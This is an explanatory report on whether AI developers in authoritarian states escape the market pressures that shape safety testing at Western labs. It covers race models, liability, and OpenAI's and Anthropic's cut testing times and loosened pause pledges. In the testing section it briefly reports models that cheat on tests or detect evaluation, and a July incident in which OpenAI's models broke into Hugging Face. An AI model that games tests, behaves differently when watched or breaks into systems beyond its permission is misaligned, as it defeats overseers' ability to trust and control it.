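# Do AI developers in authoritarian states escape the market pressures that shape safety decisions at Western firms?

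## What is the worry, and what must be true for it to hold?

Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, follows some months behind. Each developer must decide how long to test a new model, which safeguards to add, and whether to hold the model back if the tests go badly. Laws settle only part of this, so much depends on what other pressures lead a developer to be careful or to rush.

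In the West, much of the push for AI safety comes from market pressure, meaning the influence that customers, rivals, investors, insurers, lawsuits and the market for staff have on a developer. Some people fear that developers backed by authoritarian states face none of it. An American company whose model helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers could expect lawsuits, lost contracts and perhaps a falling share price. A laboratory that answered only to a ministry would face none of these, so it might release a dangerous capability quickly and without self-regulation, meaning safety limits that a developer adopts without being legally required to.

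Frontier AI developers regulate themselves mostly through pre-release evaluation and safety frameworks. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before outsiders can use it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. For example, it might say that a model able to help build a biological weapon can't be sold until certain protections work.

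### The argument in four steps

No author appears to have set out the shareholder version of this worry in full, though parts of it circulate separately. In Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the company behind the Claude models argues that democracies must lead in AI because they can then shape the rules and norms for it. Other writers rest their fear of a Chinese AI accident on Beijing's handling of past disasters, and hardly mention markets. The argument about market pressure is therefore a reconstruction, and it runs as follows:

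1. Market pressure restrains frontier developers in the West.
2. Developers in authoritarian states do not feel that pressure.
3. Nothing else restrains them.
4. They will therefore deploy models faster and with fewer safeguards.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the clearest account of how markets might restrain a Western developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls these "market-like forces". The pressure he describes comes mainly from competition for staff, and he doesn't mention shareholders. His account is also one executive's recollection of a strategy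 he has reason to defend, and he concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom as well.

Market competition can rush a developer as well as restrain it, and a developer outside the market escapes both pressures. The worry therefore holds only if the restraint is the stronger of the two, or if something other than the market, such as military rivalry, would still rush that developer.

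Evidence about shareholders is thin. Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until November 2026. At the end of that month, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), which cites Reuters. One morning's trading shows at most that investors did not punish that delay. Amodei also does not rely on markets alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes him as saying that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that liability for harm needs regulation beside it.

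The second step, that developers in authoritarian states feel no market pressure, is a factual claim, and it looks doubtful for China. The Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country, and says competition on that scale makes Silicon Valley's pace seem muted. The claim could still be partly true, because a developer may escape some market pressures but not others. A laboratory with a patient owner may not worry about this quarter's revenue but still lose its best researchers to a rival, while a company that competes hard for customers may have little to fear from lawsuits.

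Any of these pressures would encourage caution through the borne share of harm, the fraction of an accident's total harm that falls on the party that decided to take the risk. Suppose a model causes $100 million of damage and its developer loses $10 million through lawsuits and cancelled contracts. The developer's borne share is a tenth, and the other nine tenths fall on people who had no say. People who hold the worry assume that the share is even smaller in an authoritarian state. They may be right about lawsuits, but a government can raise the share by other means, such as arresting people. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, drawing on the New York Times, describes a Chinese expectation that officials would respond to a rogue AI by cutting it off and detaining those responsible.

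NDTV reports that AI models in China need registration and official approval before release, so it isn't literally true that nothing else restrains developers there. But no law requires them to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons, according to the same report. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains this pattern by what Chinese policymakers currently fear most, which is political and social trouble, from deepfakes of leaders to chatbots that make users dependent on them. A more defensible claim would be that nothing restrains Chinese developers from creating dangers that could spread beyond China. Even that claim needs qualifying, because a censor's review delays a model's release whatever the censor is looking for. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a specialist in Chinese AI regulation, recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that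 companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out their first rules.

The conclusion covers both speed and safeguards, but a developer might release models later than its American rivals and still protect them less. It might also release open weights, publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model and the developer cannot recall it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese developers have increasingly promoted this kind of release. A slow schedule does little to reduce the risk from open weights, because the developer cannot add missing safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

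Chinese AI companies also have a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with their form of government. Chan writes that they are trying to move faster because they hope to close the gap with American models. Limited computing power also leads them to think that rapid self-improvement by AI systems is far off. The Korea Times reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans talk about, and suggested that its developers might have to speed up to "feel the risks". A company in second place would have much the same reasons to hurry in any country. Showing that authoritarian rule causes fast releases would require comparing developers that are about equally far behind the leader under different forms of government, and there are few such developers outside China.

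### State control and authoritarian rule

The phrase "backed by an authoritarian state" conflates who controls the developer with what kind of government rules the country. The United States built its first atomic bombs in a government project under an elected president, while China, which is ruled by a single party, has AI companies with private founders and paying customers.

State control comes in degrees. State-run developers, which a government owns and directs, are under the most control. They include ministry laboratories, military units and state companies. Officials decide what these developers build and when they release it, and the worry is most plausible here because the government can cover losses that would bankrupt a business. A state-steered firm has private owners, but the government holds strong informal or regulatory power over it. Its managers respond to both the market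 and the government, and they may not know until a crisis which takes priority. An ordinary company is under the least control, because it has to obey the law but otherwise makes its own decisions.

Developers, including American ones, move along this range. In *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider cites the Trump administration taking Anthropic's Claude Fable offline as the first government action anywhere in the world to seriously affect a model provider. In his view, Chinese regulation had until then mostly left companies alone. Such an episode means that being private and Western is a poor indicator of freedom from government direction, though it does not make Anthropic an arm of the state.

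Authoritarian rule affects AI developers by reducing outside scrutiny. Where the ruling party controls the press, the courts and the charities, fewer outsiders can find out about a dangerous practice, publicise it or sue over it. This applies to private companies as much as to ministry laboratories. For example, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety groups in China have almost no funding, although the country has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count. The 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the government wants private donors to support services it has approved rather than set their own agenda. That leaves the state to lead on safety work. ChinaTalk found many people in Beijing who would have liked to do such work full-time, but hardly any jobs for them.

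The four steps therefore apply most fully to a state-run developer in an authoritarian state, where neither customers nor independent critics have much influence. For a state-steered firm in the same country, the argument depends more on the lack of critics than on the lack of shareholders, so the usual name for the worry, which emphasizes markets, is misleading about the cause.

### The case that profit is the danger

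Many people hold the reverse view, that the market makes AI development reckless and a developer free of it might be slower and safer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) describes a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and calls it a recipe for the worst outcomes. He wants regulation to change what the market rewards because he does not trust the companies to police themselves. He does agree with Amodei that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

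The journalist Garrison Lovely made a broader version of the case in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, where he described the struggle over AI as capitalism versus humanity. A critic replied that the Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and in 1980 spent a larger share of national output on research and development than the United States did. The critic added that the accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl give little reason to think it was more careful. The critic expected the same of China, whose government wants AI for security, control and growth and would want it under any economic system.

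Lovely replied that firms and governments have different goals. He pictured a firm as maximising profit, and a government as balancing stability, growth, military advantage, popular support and international respect. An AI able to do most human work would raise a firm's profits enormously by cutting its wage bill. A government would gain growth and military strength from it, but would also have to deal with the resulting unemployment and unrest. He thought governments were more likely to pay to reduce a risk that falls on everybody, whereas firms tend to pass the cost on to the rest of society.

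Another participant in the exchange argued that private ownership should draw more capital into AI, and sooner, because shareholders keep the returns on their investment, whereas officials who put public money into data centres do not. The critic granted that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but thought the difference too small to make the economic system a useful way of thinking about existential risk.

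Lovely's reply works well for a government that voters or protesters can punish for harm to the public. It works less well where rulers can hide an accident, and even less well where fear of a foreign enemy overrides every other aim, as it did in the Soviet weapons programmes. The Soviet examples concern projects that the state ran itself, so we can learn little from them about a private Chinese company that sells access to a model and competes with hundreds of others. It is quite possible that state ownership slows a developer down while the lack of free courts and newspapers makes it less careful, in which case the worry and its opposite would both be partly right.

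### What depends on the answer

The answer affects how far democracies can slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that developers take the time to align and safeguard their models before pushing capability further. In his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step has a limit, he argued, because if American companies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party).

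The American lead leaves little room for delay. Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost of news about his second essay and so a source to treat with caution. On those figures, Anthropic's six-week delay is 12% to 23% of the lead. Other estimates are lower. A Mozilla report of September 2026, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese, at just over four months. Six weeks would be about a third of that.

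Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, objects that in practice nobody ever judges the lead large enough. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, no one had a clear answer. She is also unpersuaded by the usual reasons for alarm. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks advanced chips, and a pause in America would not supply them. She also points out that one popular way to widen the gap is to push American AI forward, including through AI systems that build better AI systems, which is the acceleration Amodei wants to curb.

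Her objection leaves the logic of the ceiling intact, since a country that wants to stay ahead cannot give up more time than its lead. She objects to using the ceiling as a reason to wait. If no one will say how big a lead is enough, the argument can be used against any slowdown, however weak the Chinese developers turn out to be. Amodei has partly answered this objection. He has given up six weeks of his own company's lead, and thezvi reports him as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Samm Sacks (2026) describes a related habit in an Arabic column whose title translates as *What the West Has Not Understood About AI Safety in China*. Western commentators tell her that China cares only about protecting the Party, and she writes that opponents of new American safeguards use this claim as a pretext.

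Beijing rejected the proposal within days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Editors at China Daily, another state newspaper, turned the worry back on American companies, saying they talked of slowing down to blunt Chinese competition and keep their investors keen, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. A government newspaper has its own reasons to say so, but the suspicion is not confined to Beijing. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety views are sincerely held but that the companies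 are still commercially vulnerable.

None of this shows that authoritarian government in particular is the obstacle. On the day Guo spoke, President Trump also refused to slow AI development and described calls to slow it as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KNBA. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously, but she argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

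Amodei's ceiling does not depend on why Chinese projects are unpaced. A company racing for customers uses up the American lead in the same way as a laboratory racing for the army. But the reason affects what anyone could do about it. If Chinese developers hurry because of commercial rivalry, their government is partly outside the race and could order them to slow down, much as its regulators held up releases in 2023, so an agreement with Beijing would restrain the developers who are racing. If the government itself is driving the hurry, the agreement would be with the party taking the risk, and foreign inspectors would have to check the government's laboratories as well as its companies.

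## When does market pressure make a developer careful, and when careless?

A developer that delays a model for more testing bears the losses from the delay, but much of the benefit goes to people an accident would have hurt. Market pressure can change both how much the developer loses by waiting and how much of the harm from an accident it would bear.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply the economics of product safety to AI. They argue that companies in most industries have three outside incentives to make safe products: customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts make companies compensate the people they injure, and regulators set rules. These incentives are weaker for AI companies, they say, and competition weakens them further by making speed more valuable. For the sake of argument,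 they assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they think other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, will rarely make companies less careful.

### The price of another month

Suppose that a developer has finished a model and could spend another month testing it. The month would cost the developer D in lost sales or lost ground to rivals. It would also cut the chance of an accident by p, and the accident would do harm worth H in total. If the developer bears a share b of that harm and thinks only of its own gains and losses, it will wait only if:

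p × b × H > D

The following numbers are illustrative. If p is one percentage point and H is $50 billion, the month of testing prevents $500 million of harm on average. A company that would lose $200 million by waiting releases the model if its borne share is 0.1, because the delay saves it only $50 million. It waits if its borne share is 0.5, because the delay then saves it $250 million. The tipping point is 0.4. The public would be better off with the delay in both cases.

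### Customers and reputation

Customers encourage care when a failure would hurt them and they can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI buyers can tell the difference. Buyers of a complex model are much like airline passengers, who cannot check the aircraft's software. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that is little help if the first accident is catastrophic.

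Businesses that build products on a model have a stronger interest in its safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But the developer may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, not catastrophes, so it is no reason to expect that customers would make a developer test whether its model could help someone build a biological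 weapon.

Companies have a commercial reason to favor safety research that also improves their products. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed 39% as work on making better use of human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people approve of and so also makes it more helpful. They found no papers on the dangers of several AI systems interacting, and only one that built simple examples of misbehaving models to study. They did not expect companies' incentives to pursue either topic to grow much. Their count excludes unpublished work and is two years old, so it is better evidence of which research commercial incentives favor than of what developers study now.

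Delaney and colleagues also expect a good reputation for safety to attract customers and staff. But a bad reputation can hurt a developer only if outsiders find out about a failure and know whose model caused it. Askell and colleagues' argument depends on a company expecting to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. A start-up that will close without another round of funding has little reason to protect its reputation.

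One developer's accident may also damage other developers' reputations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, because they fear a backlash from the public and regulators. Such a backlash would also hurt careful developers, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. But the developer that causes the accident bears only part of the industry's loss.

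### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability directly increases the share of the harm that a developer pays for, as long as victims can identify who harmed them, prove it and collect the money. The first two are hard with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, the businesses that deploy a system and its users. Companies also don't publish everything about how they manage risk, so a victim may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice. According to the report, it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle these problems.

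Even if courts worked perfectly, a company could not pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion causes $50 billion of harm, it can pay for at most a fifth of it. With the numbers above, that company would still release its model. Askell and colleagues infer that companies may give too little weight to the most extreme accidents. The same law also deters a rich company more than a poor one, because the rich company has more to lose.

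Insurers could make developers somewhat more careful. An insurer pays when accidents happen, so it has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. If it charges every developer the same, insurance makes developers less careful, because they no longer pay for their own mistakes. Askell and colleagues also think that some AI accidents could be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. Another comment in the expert survey proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. Members would have a reason to do so because they would lose money from each other's accidents, but their combined funds would still limit what they could pay.

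### Investors and staff

Investors lose money if an accident ruins their company, but no more than they put in, and their possible gains have no such limit. A risky release can therefore look better to them than it does to the public. An investor who expects to sell after the next product launch also has little reason to worry about a disaster ten years away, but a pension fund that plans to hold its shares for longer might worry about it.

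Employees can restrain a developer when they care about the effects of their work, know what the company is doing and could easily find another job. Amodei's story of recruits telling other companies about Anthropic's safety practices depends on easy movement between jobs, because the companies were competing for the same people. The market for staff can also reward speed, since Askell and colleagues list scarce research talent among the things a company may secure by being first. If researchers prefer to work on the most capable models, a developer that slows down may lose the people whose concerns made it careful.

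### Harm to people outside the market

These channels do little to protect people who neither buy from the developer nor work for it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A driver who worries about the brakes can buy a different car, but a pedestrian has no such choice. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality.

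AI can harm people in many ways that hardly change the developer's costs. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images that people make without the subject's consent. Companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace, and the harm from misinformation has all three features. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI can increase the supply of misinformation because it is cheap to produce, which damages the information that everyone relies on in ways that are difficult to price.

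Most victims of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would also be outsiders. The developer's owners, staff and customers would therefore probably bear only a small share of the harm from the accidents that cause most concern about frontier AI, while customers press hardest about smaller failures that affect them directly. The very worst disasters are a partial exception, because they would hurt all of these people along with everyone else. But even developers who expect to suffer in a disaster may risk one to beat a rival.

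### What rivals add

Rivals mostly give a developer more to lose from delay. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that is first with a new kind of AI may win customers who later find it hard to switch, and may get scarce chips and data before others do. They admit that this advantage is uncertain, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Some research on other markets finds that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, a developer loses little by spending a month on testing, and the race is much less dangerous.

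Pharmaceutical companies also gain from reaching the market quickly, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. Companies in such an industry compete above a minimum standard of safety.

AI developers could set a minimum themselves by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law makes them wary. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter cooperation even if that fear has little legal basis. An agreement to pause development when tests reveal a particular danger could look like rivals conspiring to restrict output.

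### A race with a single winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how rivalry can lead teams to risk a disaster that they all want to avoid. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs for each team are:

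- 1 if its own AI succeeds
- 0 if there is a disaster
- 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

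Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the reduction also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity.

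The table applies the model's formulas with µ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Development is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. Adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

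The model has no shareholders, customers or courts, so the teams could be companies, ministries or armies. Two governments that fear each other may well have more enmity than two companies selling similar software. In that case, replacing the companies with government projects would make the race more dangerous, even without a profit motive.

### A race over many rounds

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes a longer race between two developers. In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money and moves it forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, v. Developers earn income each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A developer that has ignored safety throughout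 then loses everything in a disaster with probability r.

If the prize is large enough, the income from each round hardly matters. Counting the prize per round of a race at normal speed as 1, the average payoffs are:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always UNSAFE | (1 − r) × v | (1 − r) × v/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones once r is above 1 − 1/v, but that is not enough to make safety spread. Developers in the model copy whoever is doing well, and one that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival compares the totals of the two rows. The UNSAFE row has the higher total until r reaches 1 − 1/(3v).

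If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe development takes over. Below 33%, developers as a group are better off cutting corners, though the model does not count harm to anyone else. Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to make developers choose safety. Adding developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move does not help. Han and colleagues find that safe developers can restore safety in the middle range by slowing unsafe ones down, at some disadvantage to themselves. The same punishment can hold back useful development when the risk is low.

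In both models, competing with a rival for a prize is enough to make a developer reckless, even though a developer that causes a disaster loses everything it stood to gain. Making developers bear the consequences of their own accidents may therefore not be enough to prevent recklessness if the prize for winning is large.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online to play a similar game in pairs. An unsafe round moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but it raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings. The experimenters had predicted safer play when this risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose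 unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Both patterns came from exploring the data after the original predictions had failed, so they need testing again.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

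Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates a developer's wish to win from its failure to count harm to others. In the paper's model, three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy all three developers' stakes, but each counts only the third of its added danger that falls on itself. They finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

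At racing speed, delaying another month would reduce the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time, by 8.3 percentage points. The developers' impatience for returns, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, explains very little of their refusal to wait. If they count only a third of the danger, the effect of impatience triples to 0.75%, but that is still far too small, so the desire to beat the others must explain the rest.

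This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at the assumed speed, so rivalry accounts for whatever the other forces do not. The share of the extra risk due to rivalry also varies with the order in which Gan removes the two forces. Averaged over both orders, it is 65% if a race at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%. The calculation is more useful for showing that a race can happen without impatient investors than for measuring a real one.

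Gan also finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

### The same choice without shareholders

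Governments can race each other too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states rushing to deploy a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. In their model, the race is usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. Learning about a rival's strength can reduce the danger if the states discover that one is far ahead, but it can also increase the danger.

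A state that is behind may wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), it waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. This would be reassuring about a country several months behind the leader, but much less so if the two countries saw each other as mortal enemies.

The delay inequality also applies to a state project, with strategic advantage in place of sales. Suppose a month's delay costs the project $100 million in strategic value and the other illustrative numbers stay the same. With a borne share of 0.05, waiting saves the project only $25 million, so it releases the model. With a share of 0.3, waiting saves $150 million, so it delays. The share depends on whether an accident hurts the regime itself, for example through public anger or the loss of officials' careers.

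If each developer bears 30% of the harm, the state project waits, while the company in the earlier example releases because delay would cost it $200 million. The comparison reverses if the government believes that a month's delay could make it lose a war. Testing prevents $500 million of expected harm in this example, so if delay costs more than that, the project releases the model even if it bears all the harm.

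## Where has commercial pressure weakened safety practice at Western labs?

Since 2023, OpenAI has cut the time it gives some safety testers from months to days, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened promises about what they would do if a model became dangerous. A developer might well make such changes if it lost more than it gained from another month of testing. But it is hard to show that commercial pressure caused these changes, because the companies give other reasons and outsiders rarely see how they decide.

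### What a week of delay costs

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump White House on AI, argued in June 2026 that developers have a commercial reason to release models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his account, they earn back much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period.

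As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer spends $800 million training a model that will earn $50 million a week more than the one it replaces, until rivals match it 20 weeks after the planned launch. If the developer launches on time, it earns an extra $1 billion and makes a profit of $200 million. If it spends four more weeks on testing, the extra income falls by a fifth to $800 million, which only covers the cost of training.

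Strictly speaking, the training cost should not affect the decision to wait, because the developer has already spent that money and waiting costs $50 million a week either way. But a company that fails to make a profit on one model may struggle to raise money for the next, so its managers have reason to care about both costs.

The example also assumes that rivals keep to their own schedules. If every developer waited four weeks, the 20 weeks would start later but last just as long. OpenAI makes a similar case for common safety standards. According to *OpenAI Proposes Limits and Safeguards for Superintelligence* (title translated from Greek), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), the company says that pausing work on its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

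Ball's argument is only indirect evidence about testing. He was objecting to American government limits on who could use new models, and the passage gives no figure for what a week is worth. The argument also applies mainly to leading developers, since a company that never reaches the frontier has no time there to lose. But it fits a formal result in the preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) that companies release earlier when the reward for being first is larger. It also fits Amodei's description of Anthropic's delays in late 2026 as costly, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

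### Less time for testers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, after speaking to eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* reports that OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but gave some testers of its o3 model less than a week. One o3 tester said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", and called this reckless.

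Comparing six months with one week overstates the change, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while one week was the shortest access that o3 testers reported. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had three weeks with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further capabilities or risks. It also tested earlier versions of the models than those released to the public. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called that bad practice, while OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical".

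OpenAI attributes the faster testing to automation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI writes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep pace, with occasional deeper checks. This is plausible, and a model that improves only slightly on its predecessor may need less new testing. But sources also told the Financial Times that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Automation also doesn't explain why OpenAI used the time it saved to release models sooner instead of running more tests.

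The tester's remark is the most direct evidence that demand shortened the schedule, but it is weak because testers who know their deadline may still have to guess why it was set.

Other developers were also careless about safety reports that spring. Swan reports that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, Meta's report on Llama 4 was vague, and xAI had published nothing on Grok 3. OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1, saying the model was not "cutting edge". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of. Similar lapses at four rivals suggest a shared pressure, though Swan quotes nobody inside Google, Meta or xAI about the cause.

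By July 2026, outside testers still had not regained the time they had lost. Some told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests before the launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, which means that testers "have to stay on their good side". This makes it hard for testers to insist on more time.

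Some of the strain on testers has little to do with competition. Models increasingly cheat in tests or detect that they are being tested, and many score so highly on routine security tests that the results provide little information. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a harder hacking test responsibly, his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A tester may therefore learn less in a week than it would have a few years ago, even if the developer gives it just as much access.

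OpenAI has since slowed its releases. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that its new requirements delay launches. It tightened its rules after a July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Competition had not eased, so the extra caution seems to be a response to the accident. Longer internal reviews don't guarantee outside testers more time.

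### Anthropic's pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but strong protection against governments stealing its models is now only a recommendation.

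Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival developers carried on. According to the policy, if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

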